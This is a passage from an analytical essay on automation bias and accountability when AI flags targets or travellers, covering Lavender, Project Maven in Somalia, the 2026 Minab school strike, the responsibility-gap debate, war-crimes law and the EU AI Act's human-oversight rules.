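Kahn and colleagues consider the early reports of decisions in seconds "likely incorrect". Citing Washington Post reporting from December 2024, they instead attribute the results to the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They say this in a footnote without setting out the evidence, so it does not disprove what Abraham's sources described. The two explanations could also both be true, since Abraham's sources said that commanders had approved the use of Lavender's lists knowing the error rate, and had not required officers to examine why the software chose each name.

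Suppose a high threshold flags 10,000 people, 95% of them correctly, and a lower threshold flags 37,000, 90% of them correctly. Lowering the threshold raises the number of wrong flags from 500 to 3,700 before any human review. If commanders then tell reviewers to confirm only that each person is male, reviewers who obey will approve nearly all the wrong flags, even if they distrust the software. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no automation bias among Israeli personnel in their experiments, but orders like these could still lead to many wrongful approvals.

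The number of civilians killed also cannot show whether the flags were correct or the reviews careful. Abraham's sources said commanders had at times allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior militant. The military disputed this. Under such a rule, a correct flag and a careful review could still lead to many civilian deaths.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to the Maven Smart System, reached US special forces at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for Airwars, takes that date as the arrival of computer vision and compares civilian harm before and after it, using Airwars' records of alleged US strikes. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures, which are used below to calculate deaths per strike.

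| | Two years to December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths comes from the greater number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at the earlier level, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. On that basis, the additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

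The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. The shares in the table correspond to about 9 harmful strikes in the first period and at least 31 in the second. With so few, chance alone could explain the difference between the shares. A rough 95% interval for the change in the share of harmful strikes runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17.

The rules also changed at about the same time. In March 2017, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Before that, forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military began using private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased civilian harm even without Maven.

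Because the designation came in March, the earlier period includes about eight months under the looser rules. Comparing those eight months with the year after Maven arrived would separate the effects of the two changes somewhat better. A stronger design would add a country where the United States loosened its rules in the same way but did not introduce Maven. That comparison could still mislead if the fighting developed differently in the two countries.

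Maven may also have contributed to civilian deaths by helping forces find more targets, which was one of its aims. If analysts found twice as many real militants and reviewed each one just as carefully, civilian deaths could still double without any automation bias, because the software made more strikes possible.

According to Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, the accuracy of its first models was below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and sometimes below 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since engineers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video shot there. A low detection rate can also mean that software misses vehicles rather than marking harmless ones as threats. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration into military operations, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts.

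In Pentagon data from 2024, reported by Air Force Times, Maven still identified objects correctly less often than human analysts, about 60% of the time compared with 84%. In conditions such as bad weather, its accuracy fell below 30%. Such a tool might help anyway, because it can search video that no analyst has time to watch. But reviewers who accepted its labels without checking them would be less accurate than if they had looked for themselves.

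In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, The Intercept's version of the study, Shabibi (2026) concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion better than they support the headline's suggestion that AI increased deaths. Palantir, which builds the Maven Smart System, told the researchers that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but its published response includes no casualty data to test this claim.

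US military figures are no better as a test. In February 2020, US Africa Command maintained that hundreds of strikes and raids in Somalia over more than a decade had killed or injured only two civilians, a woman and a child, according to The Intercept (2020). Yet its internal documents for the first half of 2019 alone listed seven reports of attacks that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18. Airwars counts many more, partly from local reports that it usually cannot verify on the ground. A monitor's count can also rise over time because local reporting has improved, even if harm has not increased.

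### The disputed strike at Barisha

On the night of the October 2019 raid that killed Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, most US surveillance was focused on his compound near the Syrian village of Barisha. A farm worker named Barakat was travelling home with two friends about 300 metres away. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat told the broadcaster NPR that the attack killed both friends and that he lost his right arm and partial use of his left hand.

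The US military rejected his claim. The Pentagon opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. The dispute is over whether the vehicle was a threat, which someone had to judge from its route, its behaviour and whatever else the commander could see. A detection can still influence that judgement, because during a dangerous raid a vehicle near the compound could look hostile simply because it had appeared on a screen meant to show threats. To identify automation bias, an investigator would need to know what the software displayed, whether anyone tried to establish who was inside the vehicle, and how the commander treated vehicles that human observers had spotted.

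### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and a neighbouring pharmacy. Airwars (2026) recorded at least 157 deaths, mostly of children, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war.

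In March, officials told reporters that a US military inquiry had preliminarily found the United States responsible, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. The US government has not publicly accepted that conclusion. By June, according to Airwars, it had said only that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on a nearby Revolutionary Guard base. Most of what the public knows about the cause therefore comes from anonymous officials.

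#### Old data

The accounts agree that the target information was years out of date. The school had once stood inside the Revolutionary Guard's naval compound. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show a wall separating the school from the compound, built sometime between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own entrance by 2016. Images from 2018 show brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, and one from December 2025 shows dozens of children in the yard.

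Human Rights Watch (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that officers at US Central Command created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. An American analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official targeting database. A careful reviewer working only from that database could therefore have missed the note.

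#### Human checks

People had opportunities to catch the mistake. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials who said the compound had probably been on a target list that Central Command maintains and military lawyers examine. Reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images. The sources did not know whether anyone had requested that comparison.

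In July, three sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in the targeting databases to save time, as summarised in Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026). The warnings showed that some records were out of date and needed checking, and only a senior officer could approve adding such a target to a strike list. Two of the sources believed that bypassing the warnings directly contributed to the attack on the school.

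Analysts were trying to update the records for thousands of targets before the war began. They prioritized moving targets, sites that threatened US forces and places likely to be struck first. They treated fixed facilities as less urgent, so the records for several targets, including the compound next to the school, were more than ten years old. The Pentagon was still relying on a database from the 1980s that staff updated by hand, because its replacement was years behind schedule. Central Command's team of specialists in preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one full-time employee.

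The importance of the bypassed warnings depends partly on how many there were, which the published accounts do not give. If 30 of the 3,000 targets carried a warning, a small team could have checked them all in a day or two, and ignoring them would be hard to excuse. If 2,000 did, 50 analysts would have needed 80 hours each to spend two hours on every target. With warnings on two-thirds of the list, commanders would also have had little indication of which targets were most doubtful. They could still have postponed the strikes or checked the buildings closest to schools and hospitals first.

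#### The role of AI

Early suspicion fell on AI because US forces were using it widely. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that senior officials said Maven helped identify top-priority targets in Iran. The Decoder cites reports that Anthropic's Claude, then part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither claim shows that software picked the school. Albergotti's sources said people had chosen the compound in advance, and they blamed the analysts who missed the changes. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

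Reporting in September complicated that account. According to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), Pentagon investigators now listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old images and staff cuts. The headline overstates this, because AI was one of several causes the officials named and the Pentagon had published no finding. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same investigation, adds that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

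If those staff took the lack of alerts in Maven as a sign that the record was sound, they made an omission error, and the case for automation bias is fairly strong. The alleged mistake at Minab would then differ from the Patriot accidents and the reports about Lavender, in which people acted on a flag.

In CNN's account, commanders did almost the opposite. They saw an automated warning and overrode it, giving too little weight to the warning or too much to speed. Both accounts could be true of different people. Senior officers may have dismissed the warnings in the databases, while staff later in the process saw the target in Maven without any warning and assumed that someone had checked it. This would mean that the warning did not carry over from the databases to Maven, which no published account has established.

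Some outside experts suspect that the software could have helped. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that systems of this type can show the age of their data and prompt further checks, and that if Maven received outdated data, someone had failed to configure the platform properly. This argument and Palantir's reply can both be true if the function existed but Central Command had not turned it on, or had never decided who was responsible for acting on its alerts.

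#### The unpublished inquiry

In March, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary to ask how far US forces had used AI in the strikes on Iran and whether the Pentagon planned to investigate the school attack as a war crime, according to Albergotti. By July, lawmakers were demanding that the Pentagon release the findings of the inquiry into the attack (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Later that month, a letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked the defence secretary about the outdated data and the analyst's concern in 2019. CNN's sources, in a report carried by KEYT, also criticised the lack of a more thorough review by the intelligence agencies.

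In October, Bloomberg reported that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months but that the Pentagon would withhold it until after the November elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Early December brought no sign of its release. By comparison, the Navy published a censored version of its Vincennes report within seven weeks of the attack.

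### Telling automation bias from other causes

An inquiry can blame automation bias for a wrong approval only if it shows that the reviewer would probably have decided differently without the machine's output, given the same evidence, rules and time. It also has to rule out bad luck, since a reviewer can follow a reliable tool sensibly and still be wrong.

It could test the first point by giving the original case file to several groups of officers who do not know the outcome. One group would work under the original conditions, and each of the others would have one condition changed. The table uses invented percentages to illustrate how many officers might approve the wrong target, depending on the main cause of the mistake.

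| Main cause | Original conditions | Machine's output hidden | Current data supplied | Much more time | Stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 80% | 30% | 65% | 75% | 70% |
| Bad data | 80% | 80% | 10% | 75% | 75% |
| Time pressure | 80% | 75% | 65% | 25% | 70% |
| Loose rules | 80% | 80% | 70% | 75% | 20% |

With 50 officers in each group, the inquiry could usually detect a fall from 80% to 50% but could easily miss one from 80% to 65%. It would also have to include correct targets, to show whether a change simply made officers reject everything. Officers in a quiet room would not feel the stress that the Vincennes crew did, so a replay could underestimate the effect of time pressure.

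Real cases will often show more than one of these patterns. Extra time would have helped at Minab only if someone had used it to obtain a recent image. In the Patriot cases, hiding the software's classification would have left the crew with little to judge. A better comparison would show some crews the track labelled as a missile and others the same track labelled as an unidentified aircraft.

Software can make an accident worse even when nobody overtrusts it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence behind the Minab strike, but that AI systems amplify existing failures. Lawfare similarly warns that they allow bad data to cause harm faster and on a larger scale. If 1% of the records on a target list are wrong, a staff that strikes 100 targets will hit about one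 wrong place. If software lets the staff strike 1,000 targets in the same time, they will hit about ten wrong places, even if reviewers are just as careful as before. The replay would identify bad data as the cause of each mistake, even though the software had increased the number of mistakes.

Investigators could answer many of the same questions from existing records, without a replay. For Minab, the most useful record would be the log of database warnings, which would show how many targets carried a warning and who overrode each one. Copies of the Maven screens staff saw would show whether the warning had reached them, and a list of requests for new images would show whether anyone had tried to check the site. If the log shows that commanders overrode warnings as readily on targets chosen by people as on those suggested by software, time pressure or loose rules would be a better explanation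 than automation bias.

For Lavender, investigators would need to know when commanders changed the score threshold and the permitted number of civilian deaths. They would also need to know how long each reviewer spent, what evidence they opened, and how many names they rejected as well as approved. If rejections fell when commanders loosened the rules and rose again when commanders tightened them, while the software stayed the same, the rules would explain reviewers' decisions better than a general tendency to trust machines. There would be much stronger evidence of automation bias if a reviewer had plenty of time and orders to check thoroughly but never opened contrary evidence available on the screen.

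The Somalia comparison requires a list of which strikes used Maven, and that information remains classified. According to Airwars, the first public US statement that Maven had supported particular strikes came in February 2024, after attacks on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. With such a list, researchers could compare strikes made with and without the software in the same months and under the same rules. They would still need to account for the possibility that commanders used Maven for the harder cases.

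## Who answers when a wrong flag leads to harm

An inquiry can establish why a wrong flag got through without settling who should answer for the harm. For most threat flags, someone can fairly be blamed, because someone chose the threshold, the number of reviewers and the time they had. Some philosophers argue that there may be no such person when people share decisions with learning machines. Prosecutors can usually build a case against a reviewer more easily than against the people who made those design and staffing choices, and victims often struggle to get even an explanation.

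### The argument that nobody is to blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm done by machines that learn. Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007, according to Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems). Adapted to a wrong threat flag, the argument runs as follows:

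1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. The reviewer had too little time or information to control the outcome or foresee the error.
3. The developers could not predict what the software would do with new data.
4. The commander did not choose the particular person or object that the software flagged.
5. The software is not a moral agent, so it makes no sense to blame it.
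6. Therefore nobody is fairly to blame.

Oimann discusses harm that nobody intended or caused through carelessness, and sets aside easy cases, such as an engineer who deliberately programs a weapon to hit civilians.

Most people accept that blame requires some control. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, give the example of a driver who is not to blame for the damage when her wheel comes off, because she has the car checked regularly. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, suggests that a person who is not blameworthy may still owe an explanation, and perhaps an apology. A commander could owe a family an explanation of a mistaken strike even if nobody deserved punishment.

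Whether the reviewer lacked control depends on the working conditions. In *AlphaGo’s Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, Simpson imagines a ship's gun that must engage 1,000 incoming targets within five seconds while an operator holds down a button to approve the shots, which gives her five thousandths of a second per target. She is formally in the loop, but Simpson doubts that she is responsible for a mistaken shot and says it would be "exploitative" to put her in that position so that the military could hold her liable. An imagery analyst who had 20 minutes to review a flag but never opened a recent photograph of the site has a much weaker excuse.

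Simpson extends the point to commanders who receive surprising advice. In 2016, the Go-playing program AlphaGo made a move that looked bad to expert observers but later proved decisive. A commander offered an equally strange battle plan cannot tell whether it is brilliant or mistaken, and can judge it by little except the system's general record. Simpson concludes that if the commander uses the system as instructed, responsibility rests mainly with those who authorised it and regulate its use. This reasoning suits battle plans better than threat flags, because someone can often check whether a truck is a rocket launcher by finding another image or asking a person who knows the site.

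Developers can most plausibly claim that they could not foresee an error when the software keeps learning in use. Even then, they may be able to foresee a kind of error without foreseeing each instance. If tests showed that a model often mistook drilling rigs for launchers, a company that hid the result could hardly call the next such mistake unforeseeable. Oimann warns, however, that a duty to design a safe product is different from responsibility for a particular strike, which is what concerns those who believe there is a responsibility gap. The two overlap when developers make targeting decisions that commanders used to make, such as which features mark an object as a target.

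Himmelreich's main reply is that a commander who sends out an autonomous drone is partly responsible, as long as she could have chosen not to send it. His reason is that she controls whether people in the area face the risk of a mistaken attack, even though she may not control which vehicles the drone bombs. By his definition, she controls an outcome if it would reliably occur when she gave an order and would reliably not occur when she didn't.

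His reply is even stronger for reviewed flags, because the commander makes more of the relevant choices. Suppose 1,000 flags arrive in a day and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewers confirm 40 of the wrong ones if they have two minutes per flag, and 10 if they have 20 minutes. A commander who allows two minutes accepts about 30 more mistakes than she had to, even though she doesn't choose which places her force will hit by mistake. She may have a good reason, such as launchers that would fire during a longer check, but she can't claim that the number of errors was beyond her control.

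If superiors set the deadline and cut the staff, much of the responsibility is theirs. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, likewise treats any accountability gap as an institutional choice rather than inherent in the technology. Himmelreich's reply covers control but not foresight. If nobody told a commander the error rate, she may have controlled a risk without knowing its size. Her responsibility then depends on whether she should have asked.

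Even a careful organisation will sometimes hit the wrong target. Oimann describes Simpson and Vincent Müller's comparison with a bridge. If engineers build the bridge to a reasonable standard and a once-in-a-century storm destroys it, there may be nobody to blame. Simpson accepts that a mistaken killing by an autonomous weapon can be a similar accident, but only if the weapon puts civilians at less risk than they would otherwise face, and at as little risk as is technically feasible. If the same conditions apply to threat flags, a force that skipped an easy check cannot call the resulting harm an accident.

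A more common difficulty with threat flags is what philosophers call the problem of many hands. The analyst, the software company, the targeting staff and the commander may each contribute to a wrong strike, with no single contribution large enough to explain it. Oimann distinguishes this from a true responsibility gap because the group as a whole can still be responsible. This matters to victims because an institution can pay compensation and change its procedures even when none of its members deserves prison.

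### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator sometimes takes the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over the system. She compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Blaming the operator protects the system at the operator's expense, whether or not anyone planned it.

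One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and another reading misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Plant managers had ignored persistent trouble with the filters that set off the accident, and had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that the public story focused on them and largely left out the designers, managers and regulators.

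The reviewer of a threat flag could easily end up in the same position. The record of an approval shows the reviewer's name and the time, while the decision to allow two minutes per flag may appear only in a staffing plan. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, says that human review preserves a formal line of accountability, but that it is unclear whether pressing the final button is enough if the person barely understands the system. But blame does not always fall on the operator. After the Minab school strike, officials reportedly named over-reliance on AI as one of several causes.

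### Whom the public blames

Kneer and Christen tested public reactions with a story based on one of Sparrow's examples. A general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. Some of the 307 participants read that the pilot was human, and others that it was an AI system that could make its own decisions. They rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general on a seven-point scale. The table gives the differences between the two versions in standard deviations.

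| Effect of replacing the human pilot with AI | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less responsibility for the pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| More responsibility for the general | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

These effects roughly cancelled out, so the average responsibility participants assigned to the general and the pilot was about the same in both versions. Participants were also quite willing to blame the machine, although most philosophers think this makes no sense. Kneer and Christen conclude that people partly excuse humans who work with autonomous systems. This is true in that the general who sent the AI received less blame than the human pilot. But he received more blame than the general who sent a human, so using a machine did not reduce the general's blame.

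The story had no reviewer in it. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) asked about a drone operator, whose position is closer to a reviewer's. In three survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans, when the machine had more autonomy, people blamed the operator less for a mistake that killed civilians. They also trusted the operator less, while their trust in the system's reliability hardly changed.

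This can be reconciled with Elish's theory that operators take the blame for machines, because blame may fall more slowly than control. For example, if automation removed 90% of an operator's control but the public's blame fell by only 30%, the operator would still be blamed far too much. Participants in an experiment also learn how much the machine did, whereas early news reports may focus on the person who pressed the button.

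The people in a chain of command may not feel responsible either. *Command responsibility in military AI contexts* (Oimann and Salatino, 2025) reviews laboratory research in which both those who gave orders and those who carried them out felt less responsible for the result. Researchers measured this partly by asking people to estimate the time between an action and its effect, which seems shorter to people who feel they caused the effect. If several people must approve a strike, each may feel that the decision belongs to someone else. Dobos and colleagues, writing for the Australian Army Research Centre, describe the worry that soldiers who can blame their software will take less care to avoid mistakes.

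### A strike on the wrong truck

Suppose software marks a truck in a neighbouring country as a rocket launcher. An analyst has two minutes to review the label and confirms it without opening a photograph from the previous month, which shows a drilling rig. The targeting staff and a military lawyer accept the label, a commander approves the strike, and a missile kills four well-drillers. The commander had read trial results showing that one in ten of the software's launcher flags was wrong.

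Prosecutors would probably consider charging someone with the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians. Corn (2024), in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability*, notes that the definitions of war crimes concerning attacks almost always refer to conduct rather than results. The four deaths therefore do not prove that anyone committed the crime. Prosecutors would have to show what the accused knew and intended when deciding to attack. Lawyers distinguish several states of mind.

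| State of mind | What the prosecution would have to show about the commander | Could it succeed here? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | She meant to attack civilians | No |
| Practical certainty | She was virtually sure that the people at the truck were civilians | No |
| *Dolus eventualis* | She saw a real chance that they were civilians and accepted it | Possibly, because she had read the trial results |
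| Negligence | A careful officer would have checked further | Probably, but negligence is normally not enough for this crime |

The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for criminal liability for attacks on civilians, while the statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge. In an article summarised by the Asser Institute, the legal scholar Marta Bo finds that even *dolus eventualis* (foreseeing a possible harm and accepting it) could often be too demanding a standard when people work with autonomous systems.

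The automation bias that caused the analyst's mistake also makes him harder to convict of a war crime, because the more he trusted the label, the less aware he was that the truck might be harmless. Coco, another legal scholar, calls it crucial to consider this bias when deciding whether operators are criminally responsible. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, similarly describes the legal version of the responsibility gap as a situation in which a person relies on an algorithm and nobody has the guilty mind that the crime requires.

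If the commander approves 100 such strikes, knowing that each has an independent one-in-ten chance of hitting the wrong target, she can be more than 99.99% certain that at least one will. Yet before each strike she can honestly say that the target is probably a launcher. Himmelreich's argument would make her partly responsible for the overall risk, but a war-crimes prosecutor normally has to prove her state of mind about a particular attack. In 2010, German prosecutors closed their case against the colonel who ordered a strike on two fuel tankers near Kunduz, Afghanistan, because they concluded he had believed no civilians were there.

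A military court might still convict someone of a lesser offence, such as neglect of duty. The analyst would be the easiest to convict, since the software's log could show that he never opened the photograph. He would then be a clear example of Elish's crumple zone, punished for a lapse that the two-minute limit had made likely.

Command responsibility would not reach the person who set or accepted that limit if the analyst made an honest mistake, because the doctrine depends on a subordinate's crime. Oimann and Salatino explain that a superior is generally liable if she had actual control over subordinates, knew or had reason to know of their crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The trial results gave the commander reason to expect mistakes, but an honest mistake is not a war crime, and software cannot commit one.

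Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, argue that targeting software of the kind used in Gaza is creating an "accountability chasm". They want judges to adapt command responsibility and accessory liability (the rules on helping others commit crimes) rather than adopt strict liability, which would allow a conviction without proof of fault. The adapted rules could make a commander liable for ignoring a known error rate. But they might also make carelessness a war crime, and a court could not fairly apply such a rule to conduct that was lawful at the time.

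Under the law of state responsibility, a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces even if no individual is guilty. The drillers' government would need to show that the attacking force broke a rule, for example by failing to make a feasible check. The unopened photograph would be good evidence of such a failure. If the claim succeeded, the attacking state would owe reparation, which can include compensation and an apology. If the analyst had made every reasonable check and still been wrong, there might be no breach.

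The drillers' families would find it hard to use this route themselves. Their government would normally have to bring the claim, and the International Court of Justice could hear it only if both states had accepted its jurisdiction. Courts in the drillers' own country would usually have to grant the attacking state immunity. Courts in the attacking state might refuse to examine a military decision, or dismiss the case because the evidence was secret. A human-rights court might decide that the victims were outside the attacking state's jurisdiction because that state did not control the territory it bombed. After the Kunduz strike, German courts rejected relatives' claims for compensation, and in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Germany had investigated the deaths adequately.

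Every route to accountability depends on records that the attacking state holds. Investigators would need the image, the software version, the score it showed, the files each person opened and the order that set the time limit. If the software has been replaced and nobody kept the old version, investigators may be unable to reproduce the flag. The government can also keep the findings secret, as the Pentagon has so far done with its Minab inquiry.

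Better logs would help, but Filler warns that being able to trace a decision is different from holding someone accountable for it. Oimann similarly objects that technical solutions can identify who or what caused a harm without settling who is to blame. Incomplete logs could even make the result less fair, because a record of every click would show that the analyst took two minutes but might not show who decided that was enough time.

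### A refusal at the wrong border desk

Suppose Daniel Okoro, a Nigerian engineer with a valid visa, flies to Frankfurt to sign a contract. Years earlier, another man travelled to Italy on a copy of Okoro's passport. The Italian police then entered an alert in Okoro's name in the Schengen Information System, a database shared by European police and border forces. A reviewer at the German passenger-data office confirms the match because the name and date of birth are the same. An officer at the airport refuses Okoro entry, and he flies home that night without signing the contract.

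The reviewer probably did nothing wrong, because the data did match. The airport officer may have been careless if the alert came with the other man's fingerprints and nobody compared them with Okoro's. In Germany, Okoro would normally claim damages from the state, which can recover the money from the officer only if the officer acted intentionally or with gross negligence. In the United States, immunity and other limits on lawsuits can leave a traveller with nobody to sue. In 2022, the Supreme Court refused to allow a damages claim against a Border Patrol agent accused of using excessive force, partly because the case concerned border security.

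The Italian police supplied the data and are responsible for its accuracy. Only the country that entered an alert may correct or delete it, so Okoro's complaint has to reach Italy even though German officers turned him back. A correction would help on his next trip but would not restore the contract.

The German police decided to refuse him entry. They must give him written reasons and tell him how to appeal, but an appeal does not let him enter while it is pending. The German police can argue that they relied on a valid alert, and the Italian police can reply that they only supplied information. To divide the fault between them, a court would need to know what the Italian police knew about the stolen identity, what they put in the alert, and what the German officers saw on their screens.

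ETIAS, the EU's planned travel authorisation, could complicate this division because Frontex will write the screening rules while national units make the decisions. National courts can hear an appeal against a refusal, but they cannot annul the acts of an EU agency. Someone who believes the screening rule itself is discriminatory may therefore need to challenge it in the EU's own courts.

Written reasons can also lack the detail needed to challenge them. Okoro's form may state only that there is an alert against him. He can guess that someone has confused him with another person, but he cannot identify the mistake until he learns which country entered the alert and why. If his flag had come from a model's risk score, even the officer might not know what had raised the score. Rinaldi and Teo (2025), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Border and Migration Control*, observe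 that people need clear reasons to contest a decision, and that opaque AI systems may not provide them. Even under the EU court's passenger-data ruling, authorities may withhold some evidence from the traveller on security grounds.

Okoro would also have to pursue the case from Nigeria, probably through a German lawyer whose fees might exceed what he could recover. Many people in his position would give up, so a low number of successful appeals is weak evidence that an agency makes few mistakes.

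He could have even less recourse if he were flying to New York. American officers can order some travellers removed at the airport without a hearing, and courts can review those orders only on narrow grounds. If the officers instead advised the airline not to let him board in Lagos, he would never reach the border and might have no official refusal to appeal against. The airline staff might not know why the officers had objected.

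## What rules require of human reviewers, and what has been proposed

Some rules aim to make reviewers catch wrong flags before anyone is harmed. The EU's AI Act identifies automation bias as a danger, but its duties for border systems do not apply until December 2027, and it does not cover military use. American policy requires human judgment in the use of weapons, but probably does not cover separate targeting software such as Maven. Proposals to fill these gaps include audits, minimum review times and stricter limits on civilian harm, and most rest on indirect evidence.

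### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes much border software. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the Act's rules on human oversight, requires the provider (the company or agency that develops a system) to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must enable reviewers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

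Under Article 26, the deployer (the agency using the system) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a maximum error rate, a minimum review time per flag or a limit on how many flags one person may review.

The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* gives examples of border systems that count as high-risk, such as software that scores travellers from their travel history and watch-list matches, and towers or drones that detect people and prompt a patrol to respond. Software that flags a named traveller because a car journey took unusually long is also high-risk, but software that flags only the car for a technical inspection is not, even if guards routinely check the passengers as well.

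The same distinction applies at sea. Software that detects migrants' boats so that a patrol can intercept them is high-risk, but software that only alerts rescuers is outside this category, even though people could die if either system misses a boat.

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which usually means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces with a database. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover passport gates that only compare travellers with their own passport photographs, or towers that detect people without identifying them.

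Suppose an airport camera matches a woman's face to a wanted fraudster's. Two officers would have to confirm the match before anyone stopped her. A second reviewer helps most when the two judge independently, but here both would see a face the software had selected because it resembled hers. The Act's preamble also allows the system's operator to be one of the two, and suggests that an automatic record of both verifications may be enough.

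Police and border forces are exempt from the two-person rule where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. They are among the main users of the systems the rule covers, so the exemption could remove much of its effect. However, an agency cannot exempt itself without a legal basis. The rest of Article 14 still applies, as does the EU court's requirement that a person review every passenger-data match.

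These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that year, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, including those for borders and policing. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The 2024 Act gave the EU's shared border databases, including ETIAS, until the end of 2030 to adapt any AI components already in use by August 2027.

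The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Article 14 therefore protects people flagged by a border force that uses a computer-vision model to find people crossing a frontier, but not people flagged by an army that uses the same model to find rocket launchers. A security service that screens travellers could claim the exclusion, and outsiders might struggle to test that claim.

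### Why the duty is hard to enforce

A regulator who wants to punish a failure to counter automation bias first has to show that the bias occurred. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this will be difficult, partly because no standard test exists.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the EU AI Act explicitly gives the provider the duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias, although the agency controls many causes of that bias, including workload, training and working conditions. They argue that a warning in the manual would not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also argue that an agency's duty to provide competent, trained staff should include making them aware of the bias. Both readings are plausible, but courts have yet to settle them.

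Suppose an officer confirms a false face match after 15 seconds, and the traveller spends a night in a cell. The regulator can prove that the officer was wrong and quick, but cannot prove from one decision that the officer would have decided differently without the software. Psychologists usually establish a bias with experiments and many decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that repeating a review process as an experiment after each failure would cost too much.

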